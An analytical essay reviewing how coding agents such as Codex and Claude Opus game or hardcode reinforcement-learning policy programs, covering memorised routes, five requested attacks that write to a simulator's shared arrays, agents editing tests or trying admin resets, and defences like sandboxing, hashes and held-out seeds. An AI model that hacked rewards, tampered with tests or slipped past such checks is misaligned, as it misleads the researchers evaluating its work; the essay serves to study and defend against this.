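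Picking winners has a larger effect in the summary of the Atari batch. Weng scales each game's score against a human baseline and takes the median over all games. With the better observation mode for each game, the median is 0.83, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for two implementations of PPO, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. With the best single run for each game, it is 1.18. The increase from 0.83 to 1.18 comes only from selecting runs differently. Weng presents 1.18 as a looser measure of what the search reached at some point, not as a replacement for a strict comparison.

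### Codex as its own reporter

Weng discloses the Montezuma route in the essay itself, but the VizDoom branches appear only in an appendix of experiment reports. According to a note at the start of the appendix, Codex wrote these reports, so the agent that wrote the branches also wrote the account of their removal. The reports still use "I" for Weng, which makes it hard to separate what Weng checked from what Codex summarised.

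This doesn't make the account false, and an agent trying to hide its shortcuts would probably not have mentioned them. But other runs may have tried seed branches that the appendix omits, either because Codex judged them unimportant or because the runs that wrote them had long since ended. Weng also links a repository of scripts, logs and videos, so anyone could check the final programs independently of Codex's account by rerunning them on new seeds or with sticky actions.

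The appendix describes one memorised route among 342 runs, but 1 in 342 can't be taken as the rate of memorisation, because Weng doesn't say how many of the programs anyone read, and no human watched the runs as they happened. Estimating the rate would require a fairly large random sample of the programs and a fixed rule for classifying them. If a reader checked 30 of the 342 programs at random and found no gaming, the true share could still be nearly 10%. It is also uncertain how reliably a reader would recognise such code.

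### Reports from other developers

Several teams have since used similar loops, but they report more about their precautions than about gaming they caught. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, applied Weng's approach to 13 simulated problems in fluid control, such as using small jets to reduce the drag on a cylinder. Their rules prohibit changing the simulator or the reward, reading hidden variables, going around the official controls, and copying the environment to try out actions in advance. The protocol checks each program's source code before scoring and discards any program that breaks a rule. Garnier and colleagues warn that without such safeguards an agent may exploit loopholes in the simulator, and they ask researchers to publish the rejected candidates along with the prompts and logs. Dividing the number of rejected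 programs by the number proposed would come closer to a rate of gaming than anything in Weng's account.

Garnier and colleagues' ban on look-ahead shows how much the label of gaming depends on the rules. Weng's Ant program improved from 3,162 to over 6,000 after Codex gave it a local model of the robot's physics. Before each real step, the program tries dozens of small corrections in the model and carries out the first move of the best one. Garnier and colleagues would probably have rejected this program, but Weng had asked only for a reproducible program without a neural network, and planning with a model is an old and accepted technique in control engineering.

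Garnier and colleagues also tested whether a controller had become too closely fitted to the length of its episodes. The agent had developed the cylinder controller on episodes of 80 steps, and they ran it unchanged for 400. It stayed stable throughout, as did one of the two neural networks they ran for comparison, which had scored better than the controller at the original length. The other network, trained with PPO, began to lose stability shortly after step 80. On this problem, a neural network rather than the agent's controller had learned something specific to the test.

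In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write players for 568 web games, with success checks written by another agent. A program could read only what a person could see or infer from the screen, and the agent writing it could not ask for hidden information, a shortcut or an easier task. The agent could report a faulty check, such as one that declared success too early. In an experiment with 20 games, these reports raised the share of correctly built tasks from 65% to 72%. More than a quarter were still faulty, and a program can pass a faulty check without anyone intending a trick. Jiang and colleagues accept a program only if it has succeeded at least twice on every task it claims to solve. This makes a lucky pass less likely, but a stored route would also pass if both episodes began in the same way.

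*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that is the closest follow-up to Weng's work. Seven combinations of model and coding tool were given the rules of 12 games from a university programming contest, and the resulting programs were ranked against 1,920 written by human contestants. The best combination reached first place in six games. In Dorado, a game of mining and combat, the model GLM-5.3 climbed from 41st place to second. Along the way, a larger team of heroes dropped its program to 46th, and more aggressive use of one ability dropped it to 43rd. The model went back to its best version each time.

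Nothing in these climbs looks like the Montezuma route, but the scoring has the weakness described in the previous section. A run's final score is the best result from up to 16 full evaluations against the same opponents, and the agent sees the outcome against every opponent after each one. A program could therefore raise its score by adapting to those particular opponents. That is legitimate in a contest against them, but the score would be weak evidence of how the program would do against new ones.

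Gallego, however, saw no exploits in his ordinary runs. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, obtained high scores under conditions that seem to encourage gaming. They let Codex, with the newer model GPT-6 Astra, read the environment's source code, which Weng had forbidden. They gave the finished programs only the observations that a neural network would get, and scored them on held-out seeds whose results the agent never saw. In four navigation tasks on small grids, every run produced a program that succeeded in all of its test episodes, which seed branches could not have achieved.

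Part of the reason may be that there was little refinement. In DoorKey, where the player has to find a key and open a door, the agent used an average of 1,789 simulator steps to pass its own 100-episode check, including the check itself. With so few steps left for refinement, it must have written a nearly correct program almost at once. A model that can work out the rules from the source code has less need to copy moves from a trace.

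Their StarCraft programs contain constants much like those in Breakout. One type of unit retreats when an enemy comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 for a few steps after its last attack. The agent had read the simulator's source, so it could have derived these distances from the game's rules, but it could also have tuned them by trial and error during development. Testing on held-out seeds can't show which it did, since a unit's speed and range are the same on every seed.

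## Provoked exploits of the simulator

The developers in these case reports found stored answers while studying their own runs. A researcher can also ask a model to break the simulator, to test whether a flaw exists and whether the model can use it. Gallego (2026) did this in *Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas*, using the two apple-gathering games described earlier. He ran ordinary refinement loops with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse the environment and write policies that hack the reward. Opus wrote five different attacks without further guidance.

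### Writing through an interface meant for reading

When the simulator passes the live environment object to a program, Python passes the object itself instead of a copy. The program and the simulator therefore share the same arrays in memory, and any changes the program makes are still there when the simulator computes the next step.

Gallego's syntax check misses such changes because a read and a write often have the same grammar:

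```
dirty = env.waste.sum()    # counts the polluted river cells
env.waste.fill(False)      # removes all the pollution
```

Both lines call an ordinary method of the same array. A stricter validator could recognise a direct assignment such as `env.waste[:] = False` from its syntax and reject it. To catch the `fill` call, it would also have to distinguish `fill`, which writes to the array, from `sum`, which doesn't, and track the array if the program gave it another name.

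The prompts for the ordinary runs already name every array an attacker needs, including the waste and the timers that keep tagged agents out of play. They list these arrays as attributes the program can read, but no rule forbids writing to them.

### Five attacks on Cleanup

In Cleanup, the game with the river, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, collecting an apple earns a point, and firing the cleaning beam loses one. Gallego had agent 0 run each attack while the other nine agents ran an honest policy. In one set of games the nine were simple collectors that walk to the nearest apple and never clean, and in the other they ran an optimised policy that does clean. Agent 0's rewards are below, with the multiple of its honest score in brackets.

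| What agent 0 does | Against simple collectors | Against the optimised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Plays honestly (baseline) | 17 | 104 |
| Teleports onto apples | 34 (2.0×) | 1,000 (9.6×) |
| Disables its rivals by setting their timers to infinity | 103 (6.1×) | 103 (1.0×) |
| Clears all waste at every step | 765 (45×) | 765 (7.4×) |
| Makes apples appear at every step | 999 (59×) | 999 (9.6×) |
| Combines attacks | 1,000 (59×) | 1,000 (9.6×) |

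Gallego classifies teleporting and disabling rivals as state manipulation, and clearing waste and spawning apples as dynamics bypass, since these last two override the rules for how the world changes. All five programs passed the syntax check and the 50-step trial run.

The columns differ because of how the orchard works. When all ten agents are simple collectors, they gather only about 100 apples in total, at step 16 on average, and then almost nothing grows back. Teleporting gets agent 0 more of those apples, but there are few to take. Disabling the rivals gives it 103, roughly the whole crop. Against the optimised policy, disabling the rivals gains nothing because it removes the agents that clean the river. Teleporting earns the maximum of one apple per step there because the other nine agents keep the orchard growing.

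None of these attacks changes the reward calculation. The simulator still gives agent 0 one point per apple, so a reward log would show only that the agent collected a large number of apples.

### Why extra metrics missed the exploit

Gallego's richer feedback adds four social measures to the reward. Efficiency is the team's total reward per step. Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples, so it is higher when the apples last longer. The other two are peace, which is the average number of agents still in play, and equality between agents. These measures might expose a cheat that a single score would miss, because a program that takes reward for itself should lower at least one of them.

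Spawning apples among simple collectors produced an efficiency of 5.99 and a sustainability of 500.5. The best averages for refined programs in Cleanup were 2.75 and 433. The exploit beat every refined policy on efficiency in both games. Gallego writes that it also beat them all on sustainability, but several refined policies in the other game, Gathering, averaged about 503, and at least one Cleanup run also reached 503. An agent scores near 500 by collecting steadily throughout a 1,000-step episode, which is easy when the apples never run out.

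The victims also scored well. An efficiency of 5.99 means about 5,990 points for the team, so if agent 0 took 999, the other nine averaged about 555 each. If those nine had shared their apples evenly, equality would have been about 0.93, compared with a best Cleanup average of 0.54 for refined programs. These measures cover how many apples the agents ate, how evenly and how late, but not where the apples came from, so using them as feedback would encourage a model to keep the exploit and build on it.

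A limit derived from the game's rules can catch some of these attacks. In Gathering, apples grow in about 120 places and take 25 steps to regrow, so each place can supply at most 40 apples in 1,000 steps. The whole team can't collect more than about 4,800, which is an efficiency of 4.8. Gemini's best run reached 4.65, just under the limit. An evaluator could reject a score of 5.99 without reading the code. This check would usually miss teleporting, which lets one agent take apples that the rules allow to exist.

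### Ordinary runs and the cleaning table

Gallego saw no exploits in the 24 ordinary refinement runs (two games, two models, two kinds of feedback and three repetitions). Each run produced an initial program and three revisions, which makes 96 programs in all. The scores are consistent with his report. The best Cleanup run had an efficiency of 3.49, well below the 5.99 that a single cheating agent produced, and in these runs all ten agents would have been running the cheat. Still, even if the 96 programs were independent, the true exploit rate could be as high as about 3%, and it could be higher because revisions of the same program are not independent.

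The fixed table of four cleaners mentioned earlier is a milder fault that nobody had asked for. It comes from a program that Gallego refined using only reward as feedback. Agent 0 starts cleaning when the waste fraction exceeds 0.15, agent 5 at 0.20, agent 1 at 0.40 and agent 6 at 0.45. Every evaluation used ten agents, so the refinement loop could not reveal that the table suits few other team sizes.

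The table is hardcoding, but it isn't specification gaming, because the agents clean the river with legal actions as the designers intended. It also seems to be a poor strategy. A program that Gallego refined with feedback on all four social measures sends up to seven agents to clean, depending on the pollution. For Gemini, average efficiency was 2.75 with that feedback (1.44 to 3.49 across runs) and 1.79 with reward alone (1.16 to 2.57), although the ranges overlapped.

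Gallego prints only one or two programs for each kind of feedback, so the evidence linking reward-only feedback to hardcoding is weak. A reward-only run also produced the Gathering program that divides the map by the number of agents and so adapts to teams of any size.

### Safeguards in a larger search

Longer searches give a model many more chances to find a flaw. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash write C++ programs that choose moves by simulating possible continuations of a game. They trained on 50 board, card and other games and evaluated about 6,400 candidate programs per run. They warn that without strict sandboxing and other safeguards, synthesised agents discover exploits in the simulator. This warning comes from experience, but no rate can be calculated because their appendix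 on safeguards describes the main type of exploit without saying how many candidates attempted one.

The system compiles and runs every candidate in a sandbox. Before compiling, it rejects programs that are longer than 100,000 characters or fail checks on their structure. The length limit protects the compiler and the storage from runaway output such as huge lookup tables, but it does little to prevent memorisation. At 8 bits a character, a program within the limit has room for about 900 routes as long as the one that scored 400 in Montezuma's Revenge.

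The main danger in card games is that a program will read hidden information. The programs receive a game-state object that contains every player's cards. The C++ interface declares this object `const`, so the compiler rejects ordinary attempts to change it, but programs can still read all of it. A poker program that looks at its opponent's hand would win easily in development but be useless in a real game, where that hand is hidden.

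Search programs for poker usually handle hidden cards with a resampler, a function that fills in the unseen cards with a plausible guess before each simulated continuation. Li and colleagues test each new resampler on 20 simulated games. At each decision point from the second step on, they call it ten times with different random seeds and check that every sampled world has the same player to move, the same legal actions and the same observations for that player. If one world fails, they stop the evaluation and assign a penalty of −1.5 times the largest payoff in the game (or −1.5, if all payoffs are smaller than 1). This penalty is lower than any score a legitimate program could get.

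As Li and colleagues describe it, this test would also pass a resampler that copies the real hidden cards, because a copy of the real state matches the player's observations, which came from that state. The test is good at catching resamplers that guess badly, for example by dealing the opponent a card that the player already holds. Li and colleagues label such failures information leakage, but many are probably accidental bugs, so the number of rejected resamplers would be a poor measure of cheating.

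The evaluator could also detect copying by comparing the ten guesses with each other. Kuhn poker has only three cards, so a player who holds the middle one knows that the opponent has either the high or the low card. Before any betting, an honest resampler should choose each about half the time, so all ten guesses would agree only about once in 512 cases. A copying resampler's guesses would always agree. To catch subtler use of the hidden cards, the evaluator could run the resampler with the same random seed on two real states that differ only in the opponent's cards. An honest resampler should return the same world both times because it has the same information.

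Li and colleagues use static analysis, which examines code without running it, on two other functions, one that suggests promising moves and one that estimates who is winning. These functions may use only the legal actions and the observations that the game officially provides. The restriction matters most for the function that suggests moves, because the published code calls it with the real game state at the start of each turn, before the resampler has replaced anything.

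Programs can exploit a weak opponent instead of the simulator. A greedy rule, such as always capturing when possible, may beat a player that moves at random. Li and colleagues record results against a random player but exclude them from the scores that guide selection. A champion must win at least 60% of a confirmation tournament on new seeds and show a statistically significant improvement before it becomes the next opponent.

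### Interface design as a defence

Gallego lists several standard repairs but argues that sophisticated strategies need the same access that makes exploits possible. This seems too pessimistic for the attacks in his table, because the strategies he prints only read the environment. His best Gathering program, for example, searches outwards from every agent's position to find which apples each agent can reach first. It needs to read the positions, timers, walls and apples, but not to change them. It is harder to decide how much of the state a program should be able to read.

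Passing a program a copy of the environment keeps its changes out of the real game. It must be a deep copy, because an ordinary Python copy would still share the original's arrays. If each call gets its own copy, an episode with ten agents and 1,000 steps requires 10,000 copies. A full copy also includes the simulator's functions and random-number generator, so a program could run the copy forward to see what each action leads to before choosing one. Garnier and colleagues forbid this kind of look-ahead.

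**Passing observations only** removes that option as well. In the web games of *Game2Player*, Jiang and colleagues give the running program a probe's output and never the game's own trusted state. This output can include exact positions, speeds and earlier states, so the program still has plenty of information for planning. The probe is then the weak point, because a program can use any hidden answer it reports without breaking a rule.

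**Comparing the state before and after each call** detects changes but doesn't prevent them. The evaluator computes a short fingerprint of the state, called a hash, and rejects the program if the hash changes during the call. This records the attempts it detects, whereas giving the program a copy of the state makes them harmless without recording them. The hash detects changes only to the data it covers, so if it covers the positions, timers, apples and waste, a program could still replace the simulator's step function. The comparison also misses a program that changes the state, observes the consequences and restores everything before returning.

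*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models trained on programming tasks copied fixes from the project's version history and from leftover copies of the code. Its developers removed those sources. They also isolated the test files and restored them before scoring so that an agent's edits to the tests could not affect the result.

Running the policy in a separate process gives the strongest protection against writes, because the operating system keeps the two programs' memory apart. The two still exchange messages, so the remaining risk lies in what the messages contain and which requests the simulator accepts. In *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning, for example, agents worked in their own container and contacted the simulator over a network interface, but the response that listed the available actions also included the name of the hidden scenario. Across the 13 affected models,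 between 20% (Grok-4.20) and 62% (GLM-5.1) of final reports repeated that name. Repeating something the simulator sends is weak evidence of cheating, but in some sessions the agent also tried to reset the game through an administrator's route after a failed submission.

These agents acted live and could explore from a command line. Frozen policy code in a separate process has fewer opportunities to exploit the simulator if the evaluator only lets it receive an observation and return an action. It can still use legal actions to exploit bugs such as the double-counted brick in the simplified Breakout.

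### Capability and tendency

Claude Opus 4.6's attacks show that Gallego's simulator had a serious flaw that a model could find and exploit from a single request. Provoking such attacks is therefore a useful audit before a long run. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model in many environments, describes fixing 14 environment repositories where an agent could recover the solution or change data that the grader trusted. The developers first found many kinds of flaw by examining what agents did, after code review had missed them. Gallego recommends assuming that an attacker is at least as capable as the model that writes the policies.

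The same result does not measure how often a model would write an exploit when asked only for a higher score. Gallego asked Opus 4.6 for reward hacks, but in the ordinary loops he used different models and told them to maximise reward per agent. A refusal or a failed attack would also have been hard to interpret, since another prompt or a second attempt might have succeeded.

Even a small tendency to exploit the simulator can matter in a long search. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 contains a working exploit and candidates are independent. The chance of at least one exploit among Gallego's 96 programs would be about 9%, so seeing none would be unsurprising. In a search of 6,400 candidates, the number in one of Li and colleagues' runs, the chance would be 99.8%. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring program would probably keep the exploit, because a program without it would be unlikely to match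 a score 59 times the baseline.

Measuring the tendency to cheat requires an ordinary task with a known opportunity to do so. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) places agents in a mock file system with planted shortcuts, including a hidden solution file and a bug in the environment's source code. Because the shortcuts are known in advance, the system can automatically flag when an agent reads, changes or submits one. Researchers can then count attempts over many runs, but only for the planted shortcuts, which may be easier to notice than natural flaws.

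A similar experiment on policy code could leave the simulator's arrays writable, give the model the ordinary prompt, and silently compare a hash of the state before and after each call. Someone would still have to read the flagged programs, because a program might set entries of `env.apple_alive` to `False` to track which apples other agents have claimed, and accidentally delete those apples from the game. This would change the hash just as an attack does, but would probably lower the score.

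## Controlled tests on unseen seeds and in changed environments

Protecting the simulator's state stops programs from cheating through the interface, but a program that makes only legal moves can still depend on the conditions it was developed in. Experimenters measure this dependence by freezing the program, running it under other conditions and comparing the scores. Most studies change only the seeds. A few also change the environment, for example by enlarging the map or shortening the distance a player can see. Some programs that score 100% in their original environment score close to zero in the changed one.

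### Held-out seeds in 27 control tasks

In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, ten language models refined programs for 27 tasks, from balancing a pole to making a simulated humanoid walk. With returns rescaled to between 0 and 1, the starting programs averaged 0.204. The best model's programs averaged 0.728 on the test seeds, and neural networks trained with PPO averaged 0.656. The language models received no results from the test seeds, so programs that mainly stored answers for the development seeds could not have done this well.

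The 0.728 is the highest of ten test scores, so some of its lead may be luck. The next two models scored 0.720 and 0.718, so it is unlikely that the top model beat PPO by luck, but the median of the ten is about 0.659, level with PPO. Zheng and colleagues also ran the loop five times per task with one model and kept the program with the highest development score. These programs averaged 0.746 on the test seeds, compared with 0.718 for a single run. This selection did not inflate the result, because the test seeds played no part in it.

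It is harder to tell how far development scores exceeded test scores, because the paper doesn't print them side by side. It labels one of its four example learning curves "substantial gain but weak test evaluation", so a large gap occurred at least once.

The paper's analysis of edits suggests that smaller gaps might come from edits that change only the numbers in the code. Zheng and colleagues compared each program before and after an edit, ignoring the numbers, and found that 48% of edits changed only numbers. About a third of these raised the development score, but the median successful one contributed only 1.44% of the run's total gain, compared with 9.28% for successful edits that changed the program's structure. Small gains on a fixed set of seeds are the most likely to be luck. Scoring every accepted version on the test seeds after the run would show how many of these gains were real.

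One variant of the loop had an acceptance rule that happens to discourage memorisation. A new program had to beat every previously accepted program on average and score higher on at least half of the development seeds. In the hidden-exit game described earlier, an edit that stores one more answer improves only one seed in twenty, so this rule would reject it. A model that reads traces could still get past the rule by storing many answers in a single edit. The variant scored 0.654 on the test seeds, well below the ordinary loop's 0.718. The rule also rejects legitimate improvements that matter in only a few episodes, which may explain the lower score, although the comparison is between single runs.

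Zheng and colleagues replace test seeds when a game of Pong runs too long or gets stuck in an endless loop, which they attribute to the environment. In one evaluation, they replaced seeds 10016, 10020 and 10027 with 100000, 100001 and 100002. This calls for some caution because they make the replacements separately for each program, so two programs can face slightly different tests. If a program's own play causes the stall, the replacement also removes an episode in which the program was not winning.

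### Separate seeds for separate jobs in Craftax

A loop that tries hundreds of edits needs fresh seeds long before the final test. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, Gallego (2026) had coding agents refine one program for Craftax, a survival game that builds a new world for every seed. The player has 100,000 actions to gather resources, fight monsters and descend through nine floors.

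Agents screened their edits on one set of worlds and retested the promising ones on others. Retesting removes most of the luck in the screening scores, provided the agents don't retest many edits and then keep the best. This mattered because two rounds alone produced 152 candidate edits, of which nine survived. At the end of each major stage, Gallego compared the new program with the old one on another fresh set of worlds. After development ended, he froze 25 versions and ran them all on the same 2,048 unused worlds.

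Two of the versions therefore have scores from two independent tests:

| Version | Reached the last floor, stage comparison | Reached the last floor, final test |
|---|---|---|
| After round 14 | 13.82% | 15.09% |
| After round 16 | 31.45% | 30.18% |

Results on the two tests differ by about 1.3 points, which is roughly what chance produces with 2,048 worlds. The gain from round 14 to round 16 is 15 to 18 points in both tests, so it is not an effect of selection. The final program reached the last floor in 50.49% of worlds.

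Gallego planned to use 4,096 worlds in the final test but halved the number because of the running time. He decided this before seeing any outcome and kept a dated record. The order matters because an experimenter who looks at the scores first can stop when they happen to be favorable.

He also warns against counting saved states as new seeds. His agents often restarted the game from snapshots taken partway through, and one world can supply many snapshots. Ten continuations from one world share its map and much of its history, so treating them as independent tests would make a result look more precise than it is. He groups the continuations by world when estimating error.

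Testing on unseen seeds can't correct a badly chosen measure. For 15 edits from one round, Gallego compared the effect on reaching the next floor with the effect on reaching the last floor and found a negative correlation. He explains this with a hypothetical example. If a subroutine succeeds 90% of the time but leaves players so weak that only 20% of them finish, its overall success rate is 18%. If another succeeds 80% of the time and half of those players finish, its overall rate is 40%. A loop that rewarded reaching the next floor would choose the first subroutine, which would still score higher on that measure however many new worlds were tested.

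### A controller that won only on its development data

Studies rarely report how the same choice performs on both the data that produced it and fresh data, but an appendix case from Zhang and colleagues does. Codex had to write a controller for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, from a fixed set of recordings without running the simulator, so it judged candidates by how closely they matched the recorded actions. It gave most weight to moments that led to high rewards and a smaller weight to moments when the robot was nearly at rest, which resemble the start of an episode.

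At moments in the development data when the robot was nearly at rest, the chosen controller had a slightly smaller error than the baseline (0.2578 compared with 0.2595). On a separate portion of the recordings, its error was larger than the baseline's (0.3763 compared with 0.3227). The agent made no changes after this check. In 100 test episodes in the real simulator, the controller scored 3.72 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. The robot finished behind its starting point in at least 67 of those episodes.

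Selection on a small advantage would produce this reversal, but it doesn't explain the whole failure. The controller did improve on the high-reward moments it was mainly chosen for. Copying good actions in recorded situations doesn't guarantee that the robot will reach those situations on its own. Nobody ran the baseline in the simulator, so it might have fallen over too.

### What stays the same on every seed

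A held-out test estimates the average return over new seeds of one environment. Suppose some quantity c, such as the width of the screen, has the same value on every seed, and someone adds this line to a good program:

```
if c != 152: return STAY
```

The old and new programs now make identical moves in every episode, so they get the same return on every seed. Even a test on a million held-out seeds could not distinguish them, although the new program does nothing on a wider screen. The length bound has the same limit, because it guarantees only the average return over seeds.

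How much a held-out test can reveal therefore depends on what the seeds vary, and this differs greatly between the environments in these studies.

| Environment | What a new seed changes | What a program can safely hardcode |
|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking (the version without slipping) | Nothing | The whole route |
| FrozenLake | When the player slips | The map |
| Dynamic Obstacles, 8×8 | How the obstacles move | The room and the starting positions |
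| FourRooms | Doorways, start and goal | One doorway in each inner wall |
| Craftax | The whole world | The rules that generate worlds |

In CliffWalking, one of the 27 tasks used by Zheng and colleagues, the player always starts in the same corner and nothing is random. A fixed list of 13 moves gets the best possible score on every seed, so the held-out test repeats the development test. The ban on lookup tables indexed by seed doesn't rule out this list, because the moves don't depend on the seed.

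In FourRooms, the player crosses a grid that two walls divide into four rooms, and it sees only a 7×7 patch around itself. Zhang and colleagues had Codex write programs for it with and without access to the simulator's source code. All three agents with access read the code that generates the maps, learned that each inner wall has exactly one opening, and used this in their programs. Once a doorway comes into view, these programs mark the rest of that wall as solid without checking it. The programs written without access treat those squares as unknown and explore them.

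Every program reached the goal in all 100 episodes. Programs with access to the rule needed 28.4 moves on average, and those without it needed 34.4. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak because there were only three programs in each group, the averages of individual programs overlap (25.7 to 30.6 with access, 29.1 to 38.3 without), and the figures come from the agents' own development checks, which used different seeds.

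This is a real case of the hypothetical maze with its exit on the bottom row, and whether it counts as gaming again depends on the purpose of the test. Zhang and colleagues use FourRooms partly to test how well programs handle seeing only part of the map, and a program that encodes where the walls must be avoids part of that difficulty. Testing on maps that sometimes have two doorways in a wall would show how much the programs depend on the rule, but none of the reported variants does this.

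### Twenty changes to seven tasks

Zhang and colleagues did change several other things that a program can safely hardcode. They ran programs that Codex had developed for one setting, without modification, in related settings. Four of the tasks are grid games from MiniGrid: FourRooms, DoorKey, Dynamic Obstacles (crossing a room full of moving obstacles) and Memory (remembering an object seen earlier). The other three are StarCraft battles in which each unit runs its own copy of the program and sees only its surroundings. The name 8m_vs_9m means eight Marines against nine, while "s" stands for Stalkers, which shoot, and "z" for Zealots, which fight at close range.

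The table gives success or win rates in percent, averaged over three programs per task. The last column shows results for programs that the model had revised once for the new setting.

| Task | Change | Original setting | Unmodified program | Revised once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | View of 5×5 instead of 7×7 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| DoorKey | View of the whole grid | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| FourRooms | View of 5×5 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
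| FourRooms | View of the whole grid | 100 | 11 | 100 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | View of 5×5 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | View of the whole grid | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Memory | View of 5×5 or of the whole grid | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Room of 16×16 instead of 8×8 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Room of 6×6, random start | 100 | 15 | 100 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Room of 5×5, random start | 100 | 19 | 100 |
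| 3s_vs_5z | Sight of 5 instead of 9 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | Sight of 5 | 100 | 6 | 34 |
| 8m_vs_9m | Sight of 5 | 85 | 4 | 2 |
| 8m_vs_9m | Sight of 15 | 85 | 98 | 71 |
| 8m_vs_9m | Ten Marines against eleven | 85 | crash | 94 |
| 8m_vs_9m | Five Marines against six | 85 | crash | 14 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 27 Marines against 30 | 85 | crash | 0 |

Two further tests, with a sight of 15 on the Stalker maps, left the win rate at 100%.

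### Input format and hardcoding

The zeros for the changed views in MiniGrid look dramatic but are the least informative results in the table. MiniGrid programs receive the view as one long list of numbers, three for each square. A program for the 7×7 view might look up a square like this:

```
view[3 * (7 * column + row)]
```

In a list that describes a 5×5 view, the same expression for column 2, row 0 returns the contents of column 2, row 4, so the program mistakes a wall for a key, or empty floor for a door. The view of the whole grid contains more information than the original view, but programs fail there too because the list has a different length and the map no longer turns with the player.

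A score of 0% here reflects an input-format mismatch. It doesn't show that the program memorised anything, and it would be unfair to count it as gaming. Programs normally assume a fixed format, and a neural network with a fixed number of inputs would not run on the new input at all. A fairer test would convert the new view into the old format, for example by filling the missing squares with "unseen", and then check whether the program still works with less information. Zhang and colleagues did this for the neural networks in BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with written instructions, but not for the policy code in MiniGrid.

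The changed rooms in Dynamic Obstacles are better evidence of hardcoding, because the input format stays the same. In the 8×8 and 16×16 versions, the player and the obstacles start in fixed positions, and success fell by only 16 points in the larger room. The two small rooms also randomise the starting positions, and success fell to 15% and 19%. These tests change the size and the start together, so they can't fully separate the two effects, but the small drop in the larger room suggests that the starting positions caused most of the drop in the small ones. A program that sees only a patch around itself may work out where it is by counting moves from a known corner. If these programs did that, every position they computed after a random start would be wrong. The original 100% scores all came from episodes with the usual start, so held-out seeds could not have exposed an assumption that the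 start is fixed.

### A branch on the length of the input

The StarCraft program for 3s5z_vs_3s6z contains a line that lies between the two categories. Zhang and colleagues print the whole program, and it begins by measuring its own input. One of its branches, in simplified form, is

```
size = len(obs)
if size == 136 and not stalker:
    if tick <= 6:  return NORTH
    if tick <= 14: return EAST
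```

The observation on this map has 136 numbers: 4 about the unit's possible moves, 8 for each of nine enemies, 8 for each of seven allies and 4 about the unit itself. The interface didn't give the programs the map's name or the current step number, but this program counts the steps itself and identifies the map from the length of the input. The same file also checks for lengths of 48 and 85, and treats any other length as a fourth map, with 24 enemies. One more enemy on this map would make the length 144, and the program would decode the battle as if it were taking place on that fourth map.

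Reading the input according to its length is ordinary format handling, but the branch above also hardcodes movement for this one map. Every Zealot walks north for six steps and then east for eight regardless of the enemies, which is a short open-loop replay. It works because the armies start in the same places in every battle. The same branch on length selects the retreat distances of 2.8 and 5.7 quoted earlier.

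The fixed opening is clearly hardcoding, but calling it gaming would be harsh. The task was to win on each of four named maps, and a human player who knew the maps would also memorise an opening. The hardcoding still matters to anyone citing the 100% win rate as evidence of general skill at StarCraft. It also shows that a program can recognise a map without being given its name.

The printed program for 8m_vs_9m makes similar assumptions, which explain the crashes and are at least easy to notice when they cause one. It looks up each Marine's place in the formation in a list of eight unit numbers, so a ninth Marine causes an error. With only five Marines, the program looks for data on allies beyond the end of the input.

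### When a program can see less

Shortening the sight range in StarCraft from 9 to 5 cut the win rate on 8m_vs_9m from 85% to 4%. The map and the input format stayed the same, with units beyond the range appearing as zeros, so neither an unfamiliar map nor a misread input can have caused the drop.

The printed code suggests an explanation. The list of legal actions includes attacks on any enemy within 6 units of a Marine, even one out of sight, but the program looks for targets only among visible enemies. With a sight range of 5, it therefore ignores an enemy 5.5 units away, and if no other enemy is visible, the Marine keeps walking towards the enemy side. Another rule, which sends a healthy Marine forward when the nearest enemy is between 5.0 and 6.2 units away, can never apply at this sight range. The code relies on every enemy within attack range being visible, which was true in every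 episode of its development.

In 3s_vs_5z the same change caused a drop of only 7 points. The enemies there are Zealots, which have to come close to do damage, so the Stalkers see them in time. How much a hidden assumption matters therefore depends on the opponent as well as the code.

QMIX, a standard method for training teams of neural networks, won 95% of these battles, so they can still be won with a sight of 5. Policy code can also work with a small view. In BabyAI, Zhang and colleagues had the agent write a separate program for each view size, and with a view of 3×3 squares the programs succeeded in 95% to 100% of episodes on all six tasks. They needed more moves, for example 9.0 instead of 5.4 to find a red ball.

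### Selected scores and retrained networks

The scores for the original settings in the large table are probably selected development scores. Zhang and colleagues describe an independent evaluation on held-out seeds, but another of their tables lists the same figures as development-validation scores. The agent could use up to 1,600 episodes per task, enough for at most 16 complete checks of 100 episodes, and submitted the version that scored best in a complete check. A program that wins 85% of its battles has a standard error of about 3.6 points in one check, so the best of 16 equally good programs would score about 6 points above its true win rate.

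For MiniGrid, the agent stopped as soon as a program succeeded in 100 out of 100 episodes. A program with a 1% failure rate would pass this check 37% of the time. The perfect scores therefore show that the programs almost always succeed in the original setting, but the scores may not come from the sealed test.

The scores in the changed environments don't have this bias, because nobody used them to choose a program. Comparing them with the original scores therefore overstates the losses slightly, but a 6-point bias can't explain a fall from 85% to 4%.

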